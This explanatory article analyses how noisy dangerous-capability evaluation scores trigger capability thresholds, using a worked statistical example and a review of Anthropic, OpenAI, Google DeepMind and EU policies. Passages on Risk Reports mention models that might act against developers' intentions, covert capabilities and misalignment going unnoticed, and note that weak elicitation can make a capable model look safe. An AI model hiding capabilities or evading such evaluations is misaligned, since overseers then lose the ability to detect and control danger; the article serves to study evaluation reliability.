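# Noisy evaluation scores, capability thresholds and the statistics of first passage

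## Capability thresholds, noisy scores and the errors a trigger can make

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Several AI developers run these tests on their major new models and have published policies, usually called scaling policies or frontier safety policies, that tie the results to action. The central element of these policies is the capability threshold, a level of capability at which the developer commits to strengthening its safeguards or halting. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, described its original 2023 policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, which required stricter protection against misuse and theft if a model exceeded a given level. The survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve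 developers with published policies of this general kind.

It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because nobody observes capability directly and test results near the threshold can be inconclusive. Anthropic reported that some of its models had clearly approached thresholds, but that "substantial uncertainty" remained about whether they had passed them.

An estimate can fall very close to a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures in a company report of August 2026. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations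 leaned towards thinking it had not. In November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Better data may not settle such questions soon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

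### A model of a noisy check

A small amount of notation makes the problem easier to handle. For the i-th model in a series, let θᵢ stand for true capability, meaning what the model can do at its best on the tasks that matter, and let Xᵢ stand for its score. Then

Xᵢ = θᵢ + b + εᵢ

The term b is bias, an error that stays the same from check to check. If the testers' prompts and tools fail to draw out the model's best performance (a task called elicitation), b is negative. The term εᵢ is random error, which averages zero and takes a new value at every check. The simplest trigger rule fires when the score Xᵢ is at least a threshold c.

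Real policies rarely fit this model exactly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer for setting no quantitative thresholds and leaving the decision to expert deliberation, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives no detailed advance list of the evaluations that will be used to decide. The model still applies if X stands for the experts' overall estimate, because that estimate also has a bias and a random error.

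The standard deviation, written σ, is the usual measure of the size of a random error. It is the square root of the average squared error, so it is roughly the size of a typical error. When errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two thirds lie within one standard deviation of zero and about 95% within two.

In an invented example, the threshold c is 50, and the true capability of eight successive models rises from 30 to 58. Two teams test every model. Both teams' tests are unbiased and have random errors with a standard deviation of 4.

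| Model | True capability θ | Team A's score | Team B's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 27 | 34 |
| 2 | 34 | 39 | 32 |
| 3 | 35 | 34 | 41 |
| 4 | 42 | 44 | 37 |
| 5 | 45 | 52 | 46 |
| 6 | 51 | 47 | 48 |
| 7 | 53 | 59 | 47 |
| 8 | 58 | 59 | 60 |

The true crossing is at Model 6, the first model whose true capability reaches 50. The recorded crossing is the first check at which the rule fires, and the two teams record it at different models.

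Teams A and B get different results only because of luck. Team A's rule fires at Model 5, which scores 52 although its true capability is only 45, so this is a false trigger. Team B's rule does not fire for the first five models. Team B then scores Model 6 at 48 and Model 7 at 47, and both checks are missed crossings because the rule does not fire even though the models are past the threshold. The rule fires at Model 8, after a detection delay of two checks.

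Team A could have put an error bar on its 52. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard deviations either way, so here from 44 to 60. The 95% means that if testers built many intervals this way, about 95 in 100 would contain the value that the test is centred on. Team A's interval contains the true 45, but it also contains 50, so judging from this result alone, Model 5 might lie on either side of the threshold. However, the test is centred on θ + b, so if the bias b is large, a very narrow interval can still miss θ.

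Two errors are independent if knowing one gives you no information about the other. Averaging n scores with independent errors divides the standard deviation by √n, so four separate tests of Model 5 would reduce it from 4 to 2. Averaging does not reduce b or any other error the scores share. If all four tests include the same wrongly marked task, the mistake affects all four scores.

Bias can also replace one kind of failure with another. If weak elicitation had lowered every score in Team A's column by 6 points, Model 5 would have scored 46, and the rule would first have fired at Model 7, one check late instead of one check early.

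### First passage

Model 5 triggered Team A's rule because it was the first of several models to score above the threshold, not because it was special. Each earlier model had also had a chance, however small, of doing so. In probability theory, the first time a randomly varying quantity reaches a given level is its first-passage time.

Burnashev and Tchamkerten (2012), in *Estimating a Random Walk First-Passage Time from Noisy or Delayed Observations*, study a similar problem. A quantity drifts upward in random steps, and an observer with only a noisy record of it must stop as close as possible to the time it first reaches a given level. In the notation used here, let T be the first i for which θᵢ ≥ c, and R the first i for which Xᵢ ≥ c. If R < T, the trigger is false; if R > T, the detection delay is R − T.

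R depends on the whole path of scores. For the rule to fire first at Model 6, where it should, Models 1 to 5 must all score below 50 and Model 6 must score 50 or more. With independent normal errors, Model 6 has about a 60% chance of scoring at least 50, but there is a 13% chance that an earlier model has already triggered the rule. The chance that the rule first fires at Model 6 is therefore about 52%, and the chance of a late crossing is about 35%. If Model 4 had been slightly stronger, the 52% would have been lower even with no change to Model 6 or its test, so an error bar on Model 6's score can't show how likely the rule is to fire at the right model.

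We should expect a figure like 60% when a model is only just past the threshold. A similar effect occurs when manufacturers check whether a production process keeps its parts within tolerance. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) notes that a process exactly at the required standard passes about half the time.

A crossing can also go unrecorded because nobody is testing at the time. Kumar, Zodage and Santhanam (2021), in *First detection of threshold crossing events under intermittent sensing*, distinguish the first-passage time from the first detection time, which is when a sensor that switches on and off first finds the quantity above the level. Their sensor makes no errors while it is on, so all of the delay comes from the periods when it is off. In some of their cases the average detection time exceeds the average first-passage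 time by orders of magnitude, partly because the quantity can drop back below the level before the sensor switches on. AI capability mostly rises from model to model, so delays that extreme look unlikely here. But a delay counted in checks can still understate the delay in months, because the count leaves out the time between the crossing and the next check. For example, a model might pass the threshold in the middle of training and not be tested again until release.

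*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) is the closest existing treatment of AI testing. In its model, a hidden level of danger rises over time, evaluators have tests ordered by severity, and the estimate of danger is the highest level that any test detects. In one example, danger rises by one unit per time step, and a fourfold increase in the rate of detection cuts the expected delay from 1.5 steps to 0.5. If the detection rate instead collapses one unit above the threshold, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises from just under 10% to 40%.

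Bova and colleagues assume, though, that tests never overstate a model's danger. They do this to keep the mathematics tractable, and they name false positives as a useful extension. Without false positives, more sensitive testing is always better, apart from what it costs to run. If scores can also err upward, a rule that triggers more readily will shorten delays but produce more false alarms, and somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept for a shorter delay.

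### Measurement error and uneven progress

So far the true capabilities in the table have been fixed numbers. In reality they are random too, at least from the standpoint of anyone trying to predict them. A second equation describes how they move:

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + d + uᵢ

Here d is the drift, the average gain from one model to the next, and uᵢ is the amount by which a particular gain departs from that average. In the table the gains are 4, 1, 7, 3, 6, 2 and 5, so the drift is 4 and the departures have a standard deviation of 2.

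Ecologists have long used this pair of equations. *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (Auger-Méthé, Newman and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a fish stock, where births and deaths change the number of fish and a survey counts them imperfectly. A bad breeding year leaves fewer fish to breed the next year, but a counting error doesn't affect the stock. In the simplest version of the model, each year's true number depends on the previous year's, while the counting errors are independent of one another.

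The same goes for models and scores. Model 3 gained only 1 point, so every later model in the table is 3 points lower than it would have been had Model 3 made an average gain. Team B's score for Model 4 was 5 points too low, but this had no effect on Model 5.

So the uncertainty from uneven progress grows with each model, while the random error in a single score stays at 4 points. If the departures are independent, their combined standard deviation after n models is 2√n points. Even if we knew today's capability exactly, uneven progress would make a prediction four models ahead uncertain by 4 points, and a prediction sixteen models ahead uncertain by 8.

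In practice, testing the same model again is the way to distinguish measurement error from a real jump in capability. A retest draws a new ε and leaves θ unchanged. Had Team A retested Model 5, the second score would most likely have been near 45, which would have cast doubt on the alarm. If Model 5 had truly jumped to 52, the second score would probably have been near 52 again. A retest on the same tasks repeats any error those tasks share, so agreement between the two scores is weaker evidence than it seems. More testing of this sort can shrink measurement error, but it can't make progress smoother. The only protection against sudden jumps is to check often enough that capability can change little between checks.

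The distinction also means that Burnashev and Tchamkerten's numerical results do not carry over directly to scores with a fresh error at each check. In their model the observer's noise accumulates, so the observed path wanders further from the true one over time. That would suit an instrument slowly going out of calibration, but with fresh errors the observed path keeps returning to the true one.

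### What each error costs

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) write in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with serious consequences. One that is too strict can lead to needless limits on developing or releasing a model. It can also erode people's trust, so that they discount the evaluation when a real danger appears.

How serious either error is depends on when it happens. Team A's false trigger came one model early, so its developer would have paid for safeguards it was going to need at the next release anyway, which is a fairly minor mistake. The same alarm at Model 2 would have imposed them four models too soon. Team B's error left two models, both past the threshold, with safeguards meant for weaker ones, and the harm from that depends on how widely people used those models and for how long. Such delays do happen.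 Zinner quotes a filing in which Anthropic acknowledged that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration in its rate of development until afterwards.

The burden of a false trigger also varies with the threshold, so a rule that triggers easily could be sensible at a low threshold but far too burdensome at a high one. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution, accepting some false triggers to avoid missed crossings. It judged the burden reasonable for the level of protection then in question, but warned that this might not hold at higher levels.

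The harm from lost trust is harder to measure, because one error can lead to another. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing, in which people under a tight deadline dismiss an early warning as a false positive and work to justify the dismissal. If Team A's managers had treated Model 5's score of 52 as a fluke and waited for the next model, they would have been right about Model 5. Model 6's score of 47 would then have seemed to confirm their judgment, even though Model 6 was the first dangerous model.

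## How company safety policies turn scores into triggers

Teams A and B followed a one-line rule that triggered at a score of 50. A real policy also has to specify which tests count, how often to run them, who judges the results and what happens next. Anthropic has published each version of its policy since 2023, so we can see how its choices changed as its models improved.

### Fixed tests, schedules and buffers

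Anthropic's first policy came closest to a fixed rule. It paired capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The testing schedule depended partly on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains in algorithmic efficiency. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the early policy also included a sixfold safety buffer. A safety buffer is the gap between the score that triggers a rule and the threshold the rule protects. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should trigger the rule while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. Anthropic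 tested at every fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly avoided triggering the rule at one test should, at the next, still have needed 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold.

In the invented example, a buffer of 6 points would make the rule fire at 44. Team B's alarm would then go off at Model 5, one model early instead of two models late. Team A's alarm would move from Model 5 to Model 4, which is two models early.

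Other companies picked different intervals. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training.

Anthropic had trouble following its own rules. In a review published in October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with the techniques it had, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these problems posed minimal risk.

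Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect the same month, dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise one. It also raised the time limit between rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. A longer interval allows better elicitation, which reduces the bias in each score, but it also gives capability more time to rise unobserved.

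One of the original thresholds also turned out to be too low. Anthropic had planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt autonomously. By October 2024 it no longer thought that this ability, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3 safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. When a threshold is too low, even a perfectly accurate score can trigger needless safeguards.

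### Ruling a capability out

Under version 2.0, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests. It could proceed with a model under existing safeguards if it made an affirmative case that the model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. If it could not make that case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, so uncertainty alone was enough to trigger the rule.

A policy like this can make good use of rule-out evaluations, which are tests that are informative when a model fails them. Suppose a dangerous project requires working out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. A model that can't do this probably can't guide a novice through the whole project. Passing the test shows much less, because the model might still lack several other skills the project needs.

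Rule-out tests are usually easier than the dangerous task, so they tend to produce false triggers. This holds only if testers draw out the model's best performance. A model that fails because of weak prompting looks safe even if it isn't, so testers can miss a crossing. In principle, this makes the elicitation gaps that Anthropic admitted in 2024 more serious than the three-day delay.

The tests also lose their value once models start to pass them. This happened first with the tests for biological and chemical weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out, which it had been able to do for every earlier model. The safeguards included classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers) and stronger protection against theft of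 the model.

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

Anthropic responded by making the decision matter less. If a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic would have had to report on the risks from a model that pursued goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. It had already promised similar reports for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, so a missed crossing would not leave such a model without a report. Applying a safeguard regardless of the threshold works well when the safeguard is a report,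 but it would be much harder to justify for an expensive safeguard or a halt.

### From tests to Risk Reports

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In version 3.0 and later versions, the company says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It gave similar reasons in 2024, arguing that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or prove too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

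Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December. The policy relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic presents the evidence about its models and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous they are. Test scores are part of that evidence, but no particular score determines the conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how such an argument works. Its section on misaligned models, meaning models that might act against their developers' intentions, rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and four further claims support it. The report states most of these claims in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which are difficult to turn into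 error rates.

Anthropic's experts draft each report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, of their decision. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

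Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the report's coverage can end up to 30 days before publication. The company must also produce a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. There is no deadline for making that determination.

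### The threshold for automated AI research

Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI research. Anthropic would consider this to have happened if both of these conditions held:

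- It observes or expects double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. The comparison is with two rates, both in the absence of significant AI contributions to research: the rate Anthropic would expect, and the fastest rate of extended progress it has observed. Extended progress means progress over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as more staff or computing power, such that a continuation of the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

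"Double" here means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would therefore mean growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

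Anthropic added the current wording in July to settle a difficult case, in which progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI's help. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, since whatever is slowing progress might continue to cancel out AI's contribution. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. The company acknowledges that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

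The definition differs from the invented example in ways that affect its error rates. The example's threshold was a known number, 50, but here the comparison rate is an estimate with its own error, so the rule depends on two uncertain quantities. Choosing the fastest past stretch also favours stretches that random error has made look faster than they were. This would make the comparison rate slightly too high and delay the trigger, although the effect is weaker over three generations than over one. The policy also sets no minimum length for the new, faster period.

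The standard of proof is also inconsistent. The general definition requires that the acceleration "likely" relates to automation, but the detailed conditions require only that a substantial contribution is "plausible". Two careful readers who agree on all the measurements could therefore disagree about whether the threshold had been met.

Because the rule uses the word "expects", it can be triggered before any model has crossed the threshold, as happened in November 2026. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its test results, is dated 9 November. Zinner reports that Anthropic wrote there that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The declaration based on expected future models came a day later, in a regulatory filing. A trigger based on forecasts can avoid the delay of waiting for a benchmark trend to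 become clear, but it replaces measurement error with forecasting error. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

Meeting this threshold has fewer automatic consequences than meeting one did in 2023. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It also plans to report on all of this and have at least one outside expert review the reports. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but does not promise to follow them if other companies do not. It commits to delaying development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

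The company can still do more. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

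OpenAI begins with automated tests, some of which have preset scores that indicate a threshold may have been reached. It can follow these with slower, more thorough studies by experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows this structure, with separate sets of evaluations for the High and Critical biological thresholds, for Critical cybersecurity and for High self-improvement.

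Google DeepMind, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, uses a buffer more explicitly. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it runs early-warning evaluations and sets their alert threshold so that a model should trigger an alert if it might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. An alert leads to a response plan, but the full safeguards depend on a further judgement about whether the model has reached the critical level.

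This arrangement makes a false trigger less harmful. If Team A's score of 52 had only required it to start preparing safeguards and retest Model 5, the error would have done very little harm. But the alert must come early enough to leave time for the preparation. Whether it does depends on how fast capability is rising and how noisy the scores are.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk and decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty about possible gains in capability after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment, and safeguards that might fail. The code gives weak elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments as examples of what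 to consider, but it doesn't specify the size of the margin. Signatories also estimate when their models will reach the next tier, and they can express the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

### What decided each trigger

Companies have now fired their own rules several times, on very different kinds of evidence.

| Trigger | Evidence | What decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
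| Google DeepMind's cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Performance above the alert threshold | A score |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests could no longer clearly rule out the threshold | A judgement that worked like an upper bound |
| OpenAI's High biological rating for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm | A precautionary judgement |
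| OpenAI's High cyber rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | No definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish | A precautionary judgement |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Working exploits for previously unknown flaws | A judgement about demonstrated ability |
| Anthropic's automated-research threshold, November 2026 | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress | A judgement about a forecast |

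The Claude Opus 4 decision resembles an upper-bound rule, which triggers safeguards when the highest plausible value of a model's true capability reaches the threshold, even if the best estimate is lower. Anthropic did not calculate a formal bound for the threshold as a whole, but it concluded that the plausible range now reached the threshold. OpenAI reasoned similarly in its early High ratings, applying safeguards without being sure that the models needed them.

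The evidence for GPT-6 Astra came from expert-led tests. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. Finding one such flaw in a well-maintained browser can take a skilled researcher weeks, and turning it into a complete attack can take weeks more, according to *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), a Korean account of OpenAI's announcement. It adds that Astra worked without step-by-step human direction, and that OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

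A lucky guess can raise a score on a multiple-choice test but is very unlikely to produce a working exploit, so random error was unlikely to cause a false trigger here. Somebody still had to judge whether the demonstrations were broad enough to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, which refers to many hardened systems. The rule also affected the model before release. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused the model about a month earlier because it triggered safety protocols.

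Demonstrations of this sort are strong evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. If the experts had found nothing, that would have been weak evidence that it hadn't, because they might have needed more time. A policy that waited for a demonstration would therefore have few false triggers but could have long detection delays. The precautionary ratings are more prone to false triggers, and they also leave little evidence of whether they were accurate. Once Claude Opus 4 had ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic had less reason to find out whether the model had needed them.

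### The dispute over judgement

The best argument for judgement is that the fixed tests no longer distinguish between models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on Anthropic's report of the same name, notes that the company's best task-based evaluations of AI research have saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum. Every new model would trigger a rule tied to those tests, whatever its real ability. Experts can also combine many imperfect sources, which reduces noise to the extent that the sources' errors are independent.

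Fixed rules also assume that a company knows today which safeguards it will need later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives his personal view, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". On his account, the earlier rules were never as binding as they looked, because Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

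Judgement has its own bias and random error, though, and these are harder to measure. Testers can run an automated test a hundred times to see how much its score varies, but executives asked to repeat a decision would remember their previous answer. The same people also judge one model after another, so a mistaken assumption is likely to cause the same error in all their decisions.

Disagreement between informed readers gives a rough idea of the spread. After reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the automated-research threshold. She works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment. Anthropic said at the time that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra used later evidence than the researchers who had doubted that the July models crossed it,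 so the two views do not directly conflict.

Outside reviewers have also criticized the arguments. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic several times concedes versions of his objections in the August report without changing its conclusions.

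METR was more favourable about the August report's overall conclusion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, even if they had crossed the threshold. Missing a crossing of this early-warning threshold would therefore have delayed the precautions but not led to immediate disaster.

The public version of that report sounded more certain than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It called a higher figure plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR added that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative.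 Without the evidence behind a judgement, outsiders can't check it the way they can check a fixed rule against a published score.

A company that relies on judgement can also redefine a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. It published both changes with its reasons, and the July change resolved an ambiguity. But outsiders cannot easily tell a clarification from a convenient adjustment when the company making the change also benefits from it.

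The advantage of a fixed line would have been choosing the response beforehand, for instance by agreeing to begin precautions at 1.7. The August estimate would have been just as uncertain, and with a best estimate of 1.97 and a line at 2, small errors decide the result. Anthropic itself writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder safeguards. This looks like the most promising compromise, because a preset score could then start the milder precautions while experts decided on the more burdensome ones. The choice of measure would remain contentious. Some proposals base limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, but Kaplan (2026) sees three drawbacks to this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

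### No stated error rate

None of the four policies sets an acceptable rate of false triggers or missed crossings. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument", OpenAI relies on its advisory group's assessment, and Google DeepMind wants its alerts to leave an adequate buffer. The EU code comes closest. It says a safety margin should reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments, among other factors, but a developer can follow it without stating how often its own assessments may be wrong.

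If a company stated the rate of missed crossings it accepts, its other choices would be easier to check. Suppose the company in the invented example accepted a 5% chance of missing a model exactly at the threshold of 50. With unbiased scores and a standard deviation of 4, its rule would have to trigger at a score of about 43.4. Critics could then dispute the 5%, the 4 or the assumption of no bias, whereas a company that says only that its models are "sufficiently far" from a threshold gives them no number to dispute.

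## Why a score differs from true capability, and by how much

In the invented example, every score had a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. A real developer has to estimate the standard deviation from its own tests and find out where the error comes from, because repeating a test reduces only some kinds of error.

Random error has several sources. A test contains only some of the tasks its makers could have written, and a different selection would have given a different score. A language model's output is partly random, so it may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The grader, which can be a program, a person or another AI model, sometimes marks a good answer wrong or a bad one right. A run can also fail because a server crashed or the model reached a limit on time, memory or text.

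METR launches six runs of each task, about 1,000 in all, when it measures a model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software breaks, some tasks need repair and reviewers must check suspicious runs.

Errors in grading and set-up that recur in every run belong to the bias b, not to the random error ε. For example, a scoring program that rejects a correct but unusual solution will reject it every time, and a time limit that is too short will hurt performance on the longest tasks in every run.

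### Tasks, runs and standard errors

Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, applied the methods of survey statistics to AI tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). He treats the tasks in a test as a sample from a much larger, unseen population of tasks, much as a pollster treats the people interviewed as a sample of all voters. The standard error is the standard deviation that the average score would have if testers could repeat the exercise with a new sample each time. If sᵢ is the score on task i and s̄ is the average over n tasks, the estimate is

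SE = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard error of its score is very close to √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of tasks and p is the share it passes. If a model passes half of 50 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

The formula assumes independent tasks. But a test may ask five questions about one passage, or include several versions of one hacking exercise, and a model that misreads the passage will probably get all five questions wrong. Miller's remedy is to add up the deviations within each group of related tasks, called a cluster, before squaring them:

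SE (clustered) = (1/n) √[ Σ over clusters ( Σ within the cluster (sᵢ − s̄) )² ]

Errors cancel out less when results on different tasks are correlated. Suppose the 50 tasks form ten families of five, and the model always passes or fails a whole family together. The test then gives only ten independent results, and the standard error is about 16 points instead of 7. On some popular benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the simple ones.

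Testers who want a smaller error can write more tasks or run the existing ones more often. Running them again is much cheaper, but it removes only part of the error. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of success on task i, and let K be the number of runs per task. For independent tasks,

SE² = (B + W/K) / n

B is the variance of pᵢ across tasks. W is the variance within tasks, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which comes from chance in each run. Running each task K times divides W by K but doesn't change B.

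METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 show how large B can be. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we suppose that its chance of success on each of the mixed tasks was 50%, then B is 1/6 and W is 1/12, which gives the following standard errors.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
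| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 6.0 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5.8 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.9 points |

Increasing the number of runs per task from six to a hundred barely reduces the score's error. Running 300 different tasks once each, instead of 50 tasks six times each, halves it.

Data from METR's whole suite show the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined sets of repeated runs by one AI on one task. If the runs had been independent given the task's length, about 60% of the sets would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Their statistical model therefore gives less weight to additional runs on a task, which mostly repeat the results of the first few.

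Repeated runs help more when the test consists of the specific dangerous tasks of concern. If a developer wants to know whether a model can break into six particular systems, there is no wider population of tasks to sample from, so B drops out and more runs bring the score closer to the model's true capability.

The choice of tasks also affects comparisons between checks. A developer that reuses its 50 tasks on every model repeats the same task error in each check. In the second row of the table, only about 1.7 of the 6.0 points is error that changes from test to test, so a retest on the same tasks would typically differ from the first test by only two or three points.

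Comparisons between models are more precise when the models face the same tasks. A test that happens to be easy is easy for both models, so part of the error cancels when testers subtract one score from the other. Miller reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question-by-question scores on popular benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 30% smaller than if each model had faced a separate set of tasks. No such cancellation occurs when testers compare a single model's score with a fixed threshold.

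Many dangerous-capability tests have so few tasks that even these formulas fail. If a model fails all ten tasks in a test, the scores don't vary, so the estimated standard error is zero. Yet a model with a 26% chance of passing each task would fail all ten about one time in twenty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using these formulas on small tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual error bars for large samples.

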